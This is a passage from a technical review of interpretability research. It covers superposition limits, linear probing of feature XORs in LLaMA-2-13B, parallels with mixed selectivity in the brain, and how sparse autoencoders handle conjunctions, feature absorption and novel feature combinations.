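By this bound, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n arbitrary ANDs, although they can store exponentially many sparse features. The number of parameters, which grows as n², is the limit. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* similarly concludes that how many small networks fit into a larger one depends on their total parameter count, not their neuron count. A correction in August 2025 changed some of the mathematics but left this conclusion largely intact.

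The lower bound seems to contradict Hänni and colleagues. A million features have 500 billion pairs, for which √(m′ log m′) is about 3.7 million neurons, while √m is 1,000. Borobia and colleagues treat approximating a value and recovering it with a threshold as separate problems, but Shi and colleagues show that the smaller network's approximate outputs cannot account for the difference, since a threshold at 1/2 makes any output within less than 1/2 of the truth exact.

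Their explanation is that the tasks differ. Hänni and colleagues compute one fixed collection, all the pairs, so no parameters are needed to specify which ANDs it contains. Adler and Shavit's bound applies to an architecture that can compute any list in any order and does not limit a network specialised for one function. Shi and colleagues add that a fair comparison would also have to count encoding and read-out resources, precision, sparsity and depth in the same way.

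Adler and Shavit's construction is efficient only when very few features are on. The basic version allows two. To allow v, they make many copies of the network and distribute the features among them at random, so that every active pair appears in some copy without the other active features. This multiplies the number of neurons by about v2ᵛ log m. Their method for k-way ANDs, a tree of two-way ANDs, must allow at least k active features, so it needs these extra neurons too. For ten active features, v2ᵛ is about 10,000. For 64, the number of latents active per token in the GPT-4o dictionary, it is about 10²¹.

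## Do language models hold arbitrary combinations as readable directions?

The toy layers of the last section can make an XOR readable even if nothing later in the network needs it. Rohin Shah had suggested that language models often represent the XOR of two features along its own direction, even when there is no obvious reason for it. Sam Marks thought this absurd and set out to refute it in 2024, but his experiments on a real language model supported it.

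### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

Marks took 1,500 true and false statements, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and the negation of each. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text then had three features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He recorded the activation vector at the final full stop in layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, trained linear probes on 80% of the texts, and tested them on the other 20%.

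The probes detected "Alice" XOR "not" almost perfectly. Marks considered this pair the most informative because its XOR has no natural meaning. By contrast, the XOR of "not" and truth is 1 exactly when the city is in the named country, which the model has to work out to judge the statement. He got similar results when the name came at the end of the text, and with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

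With 2,400 training texts and 5,120 dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, so only its accuracy on the test texts is informative. The split was flawed because most test statements had their own negation in the training set, but this cannot explain the high accuracy. A statement and its negation share a name and differ in "not", so their XORs are opposite, and a probe that had memorised the cities would get the test statements wrong.

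Marks also centred the data by subtracting the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each one, and did the same for the unnegated statements. Afterwards, linear probes could no longer detect "not", but they could still detect its XOR with "Alice". If the activations were a sum of separate contributions from the two features, centring would have removed the contribution from "not" and left only the one from "Alice", which predicts the XOR no better than chance. Some part of the activation vector must therefore depend on both features jointly.

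As a control, he shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the overall statistics. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the XOR was no higher than the 75% that an OR rule gets. The comparison is imperfect because the flaw in the split lowers the control's accuracy, and some of its scores fell below 50%.

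Other people's quick checks gave weaker results. One commenter put the same names in front of Amazon reviews and used a different model. Probe accuracy was over 90% for both the name and the review's sentiment, but at most 75% for their XOR. In Pythia-70M, commenters found XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer, at training step 16,000. So readable XORs do not appear in every model for every pair of features.

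### If every XOR had its own direction

Marks argued that if models gave every XOR a direction, linear probes should fail as soon as the test data differed from the training data. The Fourier expansion makes the argument precise. Write each feature as +1 when off and −1 when on, as before, and suppose that the average activation for each setting of two features is

a = a₀ + g₁x₁u₁ + g₂x₂u₂ + h x₁x₂u₁₂

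where u₁, u₂ and u₁₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The numbers g₁, g₂ and h say how far the activations spread along each direction, which Marks calls salience.

Suppose a probe for feature 1 is trained only on data where feature 2 is off. Feature 1 and the XOR then always agree, so if noise is equal in every direction, the best probe points along g₁u₁ + h u₁₂ and its score is x₁(g₁² + h²). When feature 2 turns on, the XOR term changes sign and the score becomes x₁(g₁² − h²). If g₁ = h, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance.

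Probes usually generalise better than that. Marks's truth probe, trained only on statements that began with "Alice:", worked well on statements that began with "Bob:". It transferred less well from unnegated to negated statements, as one would expect, because the model needs the XOR of truth and "not" as a feature.

Shah replied that basic features are probably more salient than their XORs. If the basic feature's salience, g₁, is twice the XOR's salience, h, the basic feature's probe score keeps the right sign and 60% of its original size in the new context, so the two findings can both be true. With equal normal noise in every direction, the accuracy of an XOR probe along u₁₂ rises with h, and the accuracy of the transferred probe rises in the same way with (g₁² − h²)/√(g₁² + h²). The transferred probe is therefore at least as accurate as the XOR probe when g₁ is at least √3 (about 1.7)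 times h.

The activations in Marks's experiment fit this account. When their principal components were ranked by variance, "not" lay along the first and "Alice" along the third, while the XOR of the two became visible only from the sixth onwards.

Marks still saw a new danger for probes, since a feature that is constant in the training data, and seems irrelevant, could tilt the probe's direction. Shah considered this an ordinary spurious correlation, because feature 1 and the XOR coincide in such data. Varied data reduce the problem. If feature 2 is on in a fraction q of the examples in each class, the difference between the class averages is proportional to

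g₁u₁ + (1 − 2q)h u₁₂

so the unwanted part shrinks as q approaches 1/2 and then vanishes. But someone has to vary every feature that might matter, including those that nobody has thought of, and Marks doubted that this was feasible.

### How many XORs could fit?

Marks also pointed out that the number of parities grows exponentially with the number of features, which limits how general his result can be. If features are independent and each is on half the time, all their parities are uncorrelated, and the shares of each parity's variance that weighted sums of d numbers can explain add up to at most d. Weighted sums of LLaMA-2-13B's 5,120 dimensions could therefore exactly reproduce at most 100 such features along with all their pairwise XORs, or 12 features along with all their parities. Thresholds and rare features loosen the limit, because a detector can succeed despite a poor linear fit.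 Even so, a model cannot hold every combination of thousands of common features as an exact direction. Marks's experiments do not conflict with this, because they varied only two or three features at a time.

Shah suggested that XORs that arise by accident should be weaker the more features they combine, and a rough estimate supports him. Suppose a neuron adds up m features with random weights of similar size. Each feature then shifts the neuron's input by about 1/√m of the input's typical spread. The part of the neuron's output that depends on one feature is roughly proportional to this shift, the part that depends jointly on two features to its square, and the part that depends jointly on three to its cube. With 100 features, a two-feature term would be about a tenth the size of a single-feature term, and a three-feature term about a hundredth.

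### Why an XOR with no use might be readable

In one group of explanations, the model computes many combinations because some of them will be useful. Early layers run before it is clear which combinations later layers will need, so training might favour computing many of them in advance. A commenter compared this to reservoir computing, in which a fixed random network turns its inputs into many nonlinear functions and training fits only a linear read-out. If this is right, unused XORs should be rarer in models trained to be sparse, and deleting them should make a model worse at learning from examples in its prompt. Nobody in the discussion tested either prediction.

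Marks objected that an explanation based on usefulness must also account for why the model would compute useless XORs of two features but not XORs of three. Shah then narrowed the explanation, suggesting that a model that often has to reverse the meaning of a phrase after "not" might routinely compute XORs with "not" and use only some of them. This would not by default produce XORs of three or more features. Marks thought the idea was sensible.

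Other explanations treat the XOR as a by-product. One candidate is the construction of Hänni and colleagues, in which random neurons make every AND readable. A commenter tried something similar by passing vectors of +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers. Linear probes could read XORs of the entries when the vector consisted of many copies of a shorter one, but not when each entry was a separate feature.

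The limit on uncorrelated parities explains the difference. A vector of 1,000 separate features has about 500,000 pairs, so 1,000 outputs can explain at most 0.2% of the variance of each pair's XOR on average. If the vector is instead 50 copies of 20 features, there are only 190 distinct pairs, far fewer than the number of outputs. Language models store information redundantly, but the commenter was unsure whether they do so to this extent. Marks took his shuffled model as evidence that the readable XORs were not purely accidental. But shuffling may also destroy learned redundancy, so the control does not rule out redundancy as the explanation.

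Marks leaned towards a third possibility, that the probe adds up weak signals from many features that are useful for the model to compute. If a model has a feature for Michael Jordan, a probe can combine it with "Michael" and "Jordan" to read their XOR. For an arbitrary pair such as "Alice" and "not", the probe would need many features that each correlate slightly with the combination, or a few that do so with very little noise, and Marks found both surprising.

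The simplest by-product explanation is that a model writes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, have a limited amount of attention to divide. If one head helps to carry both features, it may carry less of the first when the second is there. The change in feature 1's contribution when feature 2 turns on is

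a(1,1) − a(0,1) − a(1,0) + a(0,0) = 4h u₁₂

where a(1,0) is the average activation with only feature 1 on, and so on. This has the same form as the coefficient of b₁b₂ in the expansion into ANDs. Any consistent change of this kind gives the XOR a direction of its own, unless the change stays within the plane of the two features' directions.

Even the rescaling that language models apply to the activation vector before each layer can make the XOR of two features linearly readable. Suppose an activation is the sum of a constant background vector and neither, one or both of two features, where all three vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. No linear probe can read the XOR from the four possible sums. Once each sum is rescaled to length 1, a probe can, but with a margin of only 0.015, compared with 0.30 for either feature alone. A probe can therefore read such an XOR well only if there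 is very little noise or if many small effects reinforce one another. This explanation fits both the low salience in LLaMA-2-13B and the failures in other models.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists had already found a similar pattern in animals. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported that many neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys have nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning that their response to a combination of task features is not the sum of their responses to each feature. Jiang and Song (2023), in *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences*, explain the benefit in terms of dimensions. If every neuron adds the effects of two features, the activity patterns for their four settings are the corners of a parallelogram. Neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity can move one corner out of the plane, and a linear read-out can then also compute XOR. Reading every Boolean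 function of k features this way takes 2ᵏ − 1 dimensions.

*Modeling the Mind* (2015) describes a test meant to isolate this effect. The experimenters added noise to neurons that responded to a single task feature until their average responses no longer differed between conditions. A decoder could still extract the type of task from the population, though its accuracy dropped sharply in the early part of each trial. However, mixed selectivity also occurs where it gives no linear read-out that would help the animal's behaviour, according to *A Survey on Reservoir Computing and its Interdisciplinary Applications* (2023), so its presence does not prove that the brain uses the combinations.

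Making many combinations readable can make it harder for a probe to generalize. If all the parities of k features had equal salience, a linear probe could read any function of the features, but the direction separating "feature 1 on" from "feature 1 off" in one setting of the other features would be perpendicular to the corresponding direction in any other setting. A probe for feature 1 trained in one setting would be useless in every other. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) reviews recordings from the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus, along with trained networks, in which these directions stay close to parallel although information about the other variables remains. Strong single-feature terms with weaker interactions would produce this result and would also explain what Marks saw.

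Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, work out how training sets this balance. They expand a network's activations over two concepts, such as shape and colour, and treat the XOR term as noise. Their measure of "abstraction" is the cosine of the angle between the shape direction for red objects and the shape direction for blue ones. In the notation used here, with shape as feature 1, this is

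(g₁² − h²)/(g₁² + h²)

which is the fraction of its original score that a transferred probe keeps. If a shape probe gets 99% on red objects, and blue ones are equally far apart and equally noisy, a cosine of 0.6 means about 92% accuracy on blue objects.

For a simple linear network, they find that abstraction settles at

(1 − √(ν_in ν_out))/(1 + √(ν_in ν_out))

where ν is the ratio h²/g₁², measured in the inputs and in the training targets. If the targets label shape and colour separately, ν_out is zero and the directions end up parallel, whatever the inputs look like. If the ratio is 1/4 in both, the cosine settles at 0.6. Language models train on the next token, and Yang and colleagues note that such targets can contain a sizeable XOR term. In ReLU networks the outcome depends less on the targets and more on the inputs.

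They also prove that, for very wide networks and symmetric data, passing values through a ReLU or a smooth S-shaped function cannot increase positive abstraction and generally reduces it. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, by removing the nonlinearity from the block of neurons just before the activations they measured. They used 18 bilingual concepts, such as the step from an English word to its Spanish translation. The cosine rose for all 18, and probes transferred at least as well for 17. Average probe accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, so the interactions from that block had reduced it only slightly.

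### Parity in later experiments

Small networks learn parity when their task requires it. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes two-layer models that learned to compute the parity of three neighbouring cells. In one of them, a second-layer neuron's output averaged 1.00 when the XOR was on and 0.00 when it was off.

A model can learn a task without holding a related combination of features as a readable direction. The models in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) learned to track a sequence of permutations. Each permutation is either even or odd, and the parity of the whole sequence is the XOR of the individual parities. Some models learned a solution in which a linear probe could read this parity from intermediate layers. In others, a probe could read it only from the last layer or not at all.

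*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) is the closest follow-up to Marks's work in pretrained language models. Lee and Kondor gave Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M texts such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." and trained a linear probe for each of the three facts. They then fitted polynomials to the three probe scores. In every layer they tested, degree 1 was enough for AND and majority, XOR needed degree 2, and three-way parity needed degree 3. For three-way parity, AUC was below 0.5 at degree 1, at most 0.68 at degree 2 and at least 0.999 at degree 3.

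These results match the theory for features that no layer has combined, but they neither confirm nor contradict Marks, because Lee and Kondor fitted the polynomials to three numbers that each track one fact. Those numbers leave out any separate XOR direction that the full activation vector might contain. A search for work since 2024 found no direct test of XOR or three-way parity on the full activations of a newer language model. Such a test would need few resources. Three-way parity would be the most informative case, because under the by-product explanations it should be much harder to read than XOR.

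### Readable and used

None of the probing results shows that LLaMA-2-13B does anything with "Alice" XOR "not". Probes find whatever correlates with their labels, and later layers may ignore it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* measures this gap for four ordinary concepts, including toxicity and truthfulness. Its method replaces the model's blocks of neurons with sparse dictionaries that imitate their output, and then traces which dictionary features contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the next token. The experimenters deleted each group of features in turn. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

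| Deleted features | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those behind the probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those behind the next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The paper describes the features behind the probes and those behind generation as largely non-overlapping. This fits the second and third rows, but the last row shows that the overlap matters a great deal. Deleting the shared features lowered the toxicity score slightly more than deleting the probe-specific features did, and it removed nearly all of the truthfulness score. In Llama-3.2-1B, deleting the features specific to the truthfulness probe had no measurable effect on the truthfulness score. The experiment also measured effects only on the next token, so it could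 miss a toxicity feature that the model uses several tokens later.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the opposite gap for function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its activations. In ten of 72 combinations of six models and twelve tasks, a vector steered the model, but the answer could not be decoded from intermediate layers using the model's own output weights. A nonlinear probe could decode it in five of those ten.

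The same experiments show that a flexible probe can easily mislead. On a task about the colours of objects, the nonlinear probe had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82 to 88% of the time. But it scored 88 to 99% on a control task that measured how well it could memorise, so its success with colours was no evidence about the model. Marks used a different kind of control, shuffling the model's weights while keeping the probe.

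One could test whether a model uses an XOR by removing the activation's component along u₁₂, leaving the two basic features in place, and checking whether the output changes. Marks did not run this test. A monitor can use a readable XOR even if the model does not, but the monitor is then less dependable, because further training could alter or erase the direction without changing the model's output. The people running the monitor could not tell from the model's behaviour that the monitor had stopped working.

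## What does a sparse autoencoder add to a linear probe?

Sam Marks chose each combination of features and then trained a probe to find it. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), training rather than a person determines the latents, and therefore which combinations someone can detect by reading them.

A standard latent outputs ReLU(w·a − θ), where w is its encoder direction and θ its threshold, so it is on exactly when w·a exceeds θ. Since w·a is a weighted sum of the features, whether the latent is on is a linear threshold function of them. A single latent can therefore detect "1 and 2" or "at least 3 of 5", but not XOR if all four settings of the two features occur. The same is true of JumpReLU latents, a common variant whose output jumps from zero to w·a at the threshold. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) concludes that both kinds of SAE assume that a flat boundary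 can separate each concept from the others.

### Combining latents

A linear probe on the latents can go further if the dictionary contains suitable ones. Here are three possible dictionaries for two features with perpendicular directions:

| Latents in the dictionary | Latents on when both features are on | XOR as a weighted sum of latents |
|---|---|---|
| "1", "2" | 2 | impossible |
| "1", "2", "1 and 2" | 3 | "1" + "2" − 2 × "1 and 2" |
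| "1 but not 2", "2 but not 1", "1 and 2" | 1 | "1 but not 2" + "2 but not 1" |

SAEs are meant to provide a dictionary with one perfect latent per feature. Such a dictionary does not help a linear probe detect XOR, because its outputs are b₁ and b₂, and a probe on them is still linear in the features. It does help with noise, because each latent applies its own threshold before the probe sums the outputs. This greatly reduces false alarms on near misses, as shown earlier.

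Another way to combine latents is to require several of them to be on at once. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a finite set of inputs, some group of ReLU latents can detect a property this way without error if and only if no activation vector without the property is a weighted average of vectors with it. When the feature directions are perpendicular, every Boolean function of the features meets this condition. XOR, for example, needs one latent for "at least one" and another for "not both".

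In superposition the test can fail. It fails for "1 or 2" with the three arrows in the plane, because the all-off activation is midway between two activations for which the OR is true. No group of latents is on together for exactly the inputs that make the OR true. Checking whether any latent is on still works if the dictionary has one latent for each of the five corners of the hexagon where the OR is true.

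These results concern latents that could exist, but trained dictionaries may not contain them. In SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues found no single latent for "has a leading space and a capital letter". At best, two latents overlapped on such tokens. Among other pairs of latents, a rule described 31% of the overlaps well, compared with 1 to 4% of the sets where one latent was on and the other off. Some overlaps were true conjunctions. For example, a latent for ancient names and one for outdated words were both on for words like "fossil". Other overlaps had no apparent meaning, even when the two latents were on together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

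### Latents that compete

In a TopK SAE, a latent fires only if its score is positive and among the k highest, which lets a single latent compute XOR. Take k = 1 and two latents with these scores:

- latent A: b₁ + b₂ − 1/2
- latent B: 3(b₁ + b₂) − 4

When neither feature is on, both latents have negative scores and neither fires. When one feature is on, A scores 1/2 and B scores −1, so A fires. When both are on, A scores 3/2 and B scores 2, so only B fires, because only one latent can be active at a time. Latent A therefore fires if and only if exactly one of the two features is on.

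Competition between latents seems to help in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested SAEs on ten image classes and five levels of star rating for reviews. With ReLU SAEs, 13 of these 15 properties were easiest to detect by combining several latents. When they also included TopK SAEs, a single TopK latent gave the best result for 12 of the 15.

However, in a text with many features, TopK can set a high-scoring latent to zero because k others score higher. Hindupur and colleagues add that a fixed k suits concepts that all need about the same number of latents, and real concepts may not. Tillman and Mossing replaced TopK with a fixed threshold after training, so that each latent no longer depends on the others' scores and is again a linear threshold function.

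### Why sparsity favours merged latents

SAE training penalises active latents, and the table above shows how this affects conjunctions. If the activation with both features on is φ₁ + φ₂, adding a latent for "1 and 2" to separate latents for "1" and "2" means one more active latent without a better reconstruction. The extra latent is useful if an earlier layer has written the conjunction along its own direction. Otherwise, the sparsity penalty favours the dictionary in the last row, where one merged latent replaces the two separate ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a "red triangle" latent replacing "red" and "triangle", and counts this as a failure because it prevents the SAE from learning the basic features.

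In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the activations of a small network that compressed four features into two dimensions. The features came in two sets of two, and every input had one feature from each set, like a colour and a shape. The network stored the two members of a set as opposite directions. The SAEs mostly learned the four possible pairs instead of the four features. In one group of five SAEs, only one found any of the individual features.

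The penalty in this experiment is the sum of the latents' outputs. If each feature has strength 1, two separate latents output 1 each, for a penalty of 2. A single latent for the pair, with direction (φ₁ + φ₂)/√2, outputs √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Either way, a dictionary of four latents reconstructs the input perfectly.

Anders and colleagues were surprised that merging persisted when the two strengths varied independently. The same calculation can explain this. Two neighbouring pair latents can together reconstruct the input with a penalty of √2 times the larger strength. If both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, merging has an average penalty of 0.94, slightly below the average of 1 for separate latents.

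When 75% of inputs contained only one feature, SAEs found the true features more often, but not reliably. The penalty doesn't explain these failures, because with perfect reconstruction it averages 0.63 for separate latents and 0.77 for merged ones. Training apparently sometimes produces a worse dictionary than the best available, so a better penalty might not be enough to prevent merging.

Two sets of two features are also unusually favourable to merging, because there are only as many pairs, taking one feature from each set, as there are features. Two sets of ten have 20 features but 100 pairs, and Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to learn the individual features when the sets are large. Merging helps a dictionary of limited size most when the features often occur together. Two independent features that are each on for one token in 8,000, the average rate for latents in the GPT-4o dictionary,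 occur together on one token in 64 million. A merged latent for them would barely reduce the training loss, so training on ordinary text is unlikely to produce one.

### Latents with exceptions

Sparsity has a different effect when one feature always accompanies another. Every token "short" starts with S, so "starts with S" is a parent feature and "short" its child. If feature 1 is the parent and feature 2 the child, the activation can be written in two ways:

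b₁φ₁ + b₂φ₂ = (b₁ − b₂)φ₁ + b₂(φ₁ + φ₂)

When the child is on, two latents are active on the left side but only one on the right. On the right, the child's latent adds both directions to the reconstruction, and the parent's latent is off. The parent's latent now represents "starts with S and is not the word 'short'". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

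"A is for Absorption" first demonstrates feature absorption in a toy model with four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the SAE learned one latent for each. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was on. The latents for the other two features were unaffected.

The same pattern appears in Gemma-2-2B. One latent appeared to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught). But on "short", a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had only about a fifth of the S latent's similarity to a linear probe for "starts with S", but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Deleting its output strongly reduced the model's tendency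 to name S as the first letter. Deleting only the part of that output perpendicular to the probe's direction had little effect. The model still had the information that "short" starts with S, but someone watching only the S latent would have missed it.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. They probably undercounted it, because they included only cases where the parent's latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes over. No SAE's first-letter latents matched the F1 of linear probes trained on the raw activations.

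A probe on several latents can repair the gap by adding the child's latent to the parent's. If a parent has many children, someone has to find them all, or there must be enough labelled examples to identify them by fitting the probe. The gap also affects conjunctions, because a detector that requires both the "starts with S" latent and some other latent will miss every case involving "short".

In a later study of 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues found that 99.99% of absorbing latents were not true children of the latent they took over from. About half of the tokens they fired on did not start with the relevant letter. In one TopK SAE, the latent for S missed 682 tokens that start with S, and 306 of those activated a latent for "st", which also fired on "estanding". The S latent usually had a positive score on the tokens it missed, but too many other latents scored higher for it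 to fire.

Allowing more active latents reduces absorption. Zhang and colleagues found that as the number of active latents grew, the chance of the parent's latent firing along with the child's rose from 0.41 to 0.99, but by then the latents were firing on several unrelated things. *C²R* (2026) instead attributes absorption to penalties applied to each input separately, and reports that a training term for consistency across inputs reduces absorption without worsening reconstruction.

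A strong enough penalty can also remove the children. Suppose k children of one parent are on, and each adds a component of length α, perpendicular to the others, that the parent's direction doesn't capture. If each active latent costs λ, a latent for every child costs kλ in total. A single latent for the parent costs λ plus a squared error of kα². The two are equal at

λ = α²k/(k − 1)

*HiPACE* (2026) gives this same threshold. It also calls this loss of detail "absorption", although Chanin and colleagues use that word for the reverse. When two children are active, dropping them lowers the dictionary's training loss once λ exceeds 2α².

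### When separate features win

The evidence so far suggests that SAE latents are by-products of a penalty, but a theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) suggests otherwise. Suppose every activation vector is an exact weighted sum of at most K out of M feature directions, and the directions are far enough from linearly dependent that no two different sums of this kind give the same vector. Suppose also that any K features can occur together and that their strengths vary freely. Then any other dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least K entries on some input, and at least 2K on some input if it has fewer than M entries.

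They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This one word is enough until a tree appears on its own. The person then needs a second word for "no sidewalk", so merging "sidewalk" and "tree" hasn't reduced the number of words needed.

The proof links each original direction to the entries in the rival dictionary that reconstruct it. If the rival dictionary never uses 2K entries at once, every group of original directions is linked to at least as many entries as there are directions in the group. By Hall's marriage theorem, each original direction can then be matched to a different entry, so the rival dictionary has at least M entries.

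The theorem's conditions exclude much of what this section describes. Features that are only on or off don't meet the richness condition, because their strengths don't vary. With at most two such features on, a dictionary with an entry for every feature and every pair needs only one entry per input instead of up to two. The theorem also requires the rival dictionary's directions to be far from linearly dependent. For K of 2 or more, this rules out a rival that uses K or more entries at a time and contains a merged entry and both of its parts.

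Parents and children are not rich either, since the child never occurs alone. Peng and colleagues prove separately that a large enough dictionary recovers when each common parent and child is active. In their result, the child can be stronger than the parent, which prevents the kind of absorption Chanin and colleagues found. Absorption would require the parent's latent to output b₁ − b₂, which is negative when the child is stronger, and a latent cannot output a negative number. If a child is never stronger than its parent, absorption remains possible.

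Their experiments give the theory some support. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had close matches in every larger SAE. A parent feature also disappeared and returned as the SAEs grew. In the smallest SAE, the best latent for words starting with "a" detected at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, such as those starting with "ab". In the 2,048-latent SAE, the best latent detected only 24% to 39% of the words in three of the groups. In the 131,072-latent SAE, it detected at least 93% in all four.

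This appears to conflict with the finding that wider SAEs absorb more, but Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents in their larger SAEs. When they allowed the smaller SAEs just as many, the parent no longer disappeared. Too tight a limit on active latents may therefore cause much of the absorption. However, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a theoretical analysis by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, finds that standard SAEs recover the true features only when those features are extremely sparse, and that otherwise some shrink or vanish.

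Even a sparse autoencoder that fully separated the features (the first row of the table) would not make XOR readable from its latents. A detector would get clean inputs but would still have to combine them.

### Familiar features in new combinations

An SAE learns its encoder from the combinations of features in its training data, so it may fail on other combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues test this with artificial activations whose true features are known. Each input mixes a few features with strengths between 0 and 1, and the task is to decide whether the strength of feature 1 exceeds 1/2. When feature 1 is on, the other active features come from one half of the feature list in the training data and from the other half in the test data. A method that has learned to rely on the features that accompany feature 1 in training will therefore fail on the test data.

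They compare linear probes and SAEs with per-input sparse coding, which solves a new optimisation problem for each activation vector. The algorithm, FISTA, starts with every direction's strength at zero. It compares the reconstruction with the activation, adjusts all the strengths to reduce the error, sets small ones to zero and repeats, typically 100 to 300 times. When two directions overlap, raising the strength of one reduces the evidence for the other. An SAE encoder cannot make this correction because it computes all the strengths in a single step. As a compromise, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an encoder that repeats a learned correction five times.

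FISTA's accuracy depends on its dictionary. With the true feature directions as the dictionary, it was about 97% accurate on the new combinations for every number of features from 50 to 10,000, so the activations contained enough information to solve the task. When FISTA used a dictionary learned from the data, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. With more features, the learned dictionary got worse, and FISTA was less accurate than the linear probe. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

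More training data helped only FISTA with a learned dictionary. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and ten active at a time, the correlation between the true feature strengths and those FISTA inferred rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 training examples. Probes on SAE latents remained worse than probes on raw activations, however much data they had.

To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's decoder directions and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Recovery barely improved. The decoder vectors had the right lengths but often pointed in the wrong directions. Their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 depending on the type of SAE, where 1 is a perfect match. They conclude that the main obstacle is learning the dictionary.

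The comparison puts the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs at a disadvantage, because about 90% of their latents were active, compared with 1% or fewer in the language-model SAEs described earlier. Stronger sparsity penalties might have produced better dictionaries. The task also tests only whether a method can read one feature when it appears with a new combination of other features, which is easier than detecting a new conjunction. But detecting a conjunction requires reading its component features reliably in new combinations, so failure on this task suggests that a method would also struggle to detect new conjunctions.

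For real models nobody knows the true features, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare accuracy on eight text-classification datasets. In each case they trained a linear probe on what the method produced:

| Input to the probe | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE latents | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| FISTA with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

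On Gemma-2-2B, FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets and beat the raw activations on six. Its average gain over raw activations was only 0.17 percentage points in both models, and it takes hundreds of steps per input. None of the datasets holds out combinations of features, so the results don't show whether FISTA's advantage on new combinations carries over to language models.

Other evidence suggests that SAE latents combine less neatly in natural text than in synthetic data. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares the sets of latents that are active before and after a controlled change in meaning. The sets behaved like lists of separate features on synthetic inputs, but in natural text the change in the set did not match the change in meaning.

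### Dictionaries that multiply latents

An ordinary SAE decoder only adds. If a model represents "Starbucks" as more than "star" plus "coffee", the SAE must either give the company its own latent or reconstruct it badly. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, let the decoder multiply latents as well. If the latents' outputs are z₁, z₂ and so on, the reconstruction is

constant + Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ + Σ zᵢzⱼzₗdᵢⱼₗ

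where each dᵢ is an ordinary decoder direction, and dᵢⱼ and dᵢⱼₗ are directions for pairs and triples. This matches the pattern in Marks's experiment, where part of the activation depended on two features jointly.

With 16,384 latents there are 134 million pairs, too many to store a direction for each. PolySAE instead reduces the latents to a small set of weighted sums, typically 64, then squares and cubes these and maps the results back to activation space. For GPT-2 Small this adds about 3% to the SAE's parameters. The encoder keeps its usual form, so the decoder's multiplication doesn't let a single latent detect anything new. But training can find different latents, because the decoder no longer needs a merged latent for every combination that has its own direction.

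Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three ways of enforcing sparsity. Reconstruction error was similar, but when a classifier could use only the best latent, PolySAE's average F1 over six tasks was about 8 points higher. The gain was smallest in the largest model, Gemma-2-2B, at 3.3 points, compared with 11.7 in GPT-2 Small.

Much of this advantage comes from concentrating information in fewer latents. The reported figures imply an average lead of about 5.5 points with five latents instead of one, and almost no lead for Gemma-2-2B. The ordinary SAE was 7 points ahead with TopK on that model.

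The products don't just record which features often appear together. For each pair of latents in GPT-2 Small, Koromilas and colleagues compared the strength of the learned interaction with how often the two were active together, and found a correlation of only 0.06. The correlation was 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE latents, but that is a weak baseline because covariance itself measures how latents vary together. The low correlation also doesn't prove that the interactions are meaningful. All the pairs share the same 64 sums, so fitting one pair can give another a strong interaction by accident.

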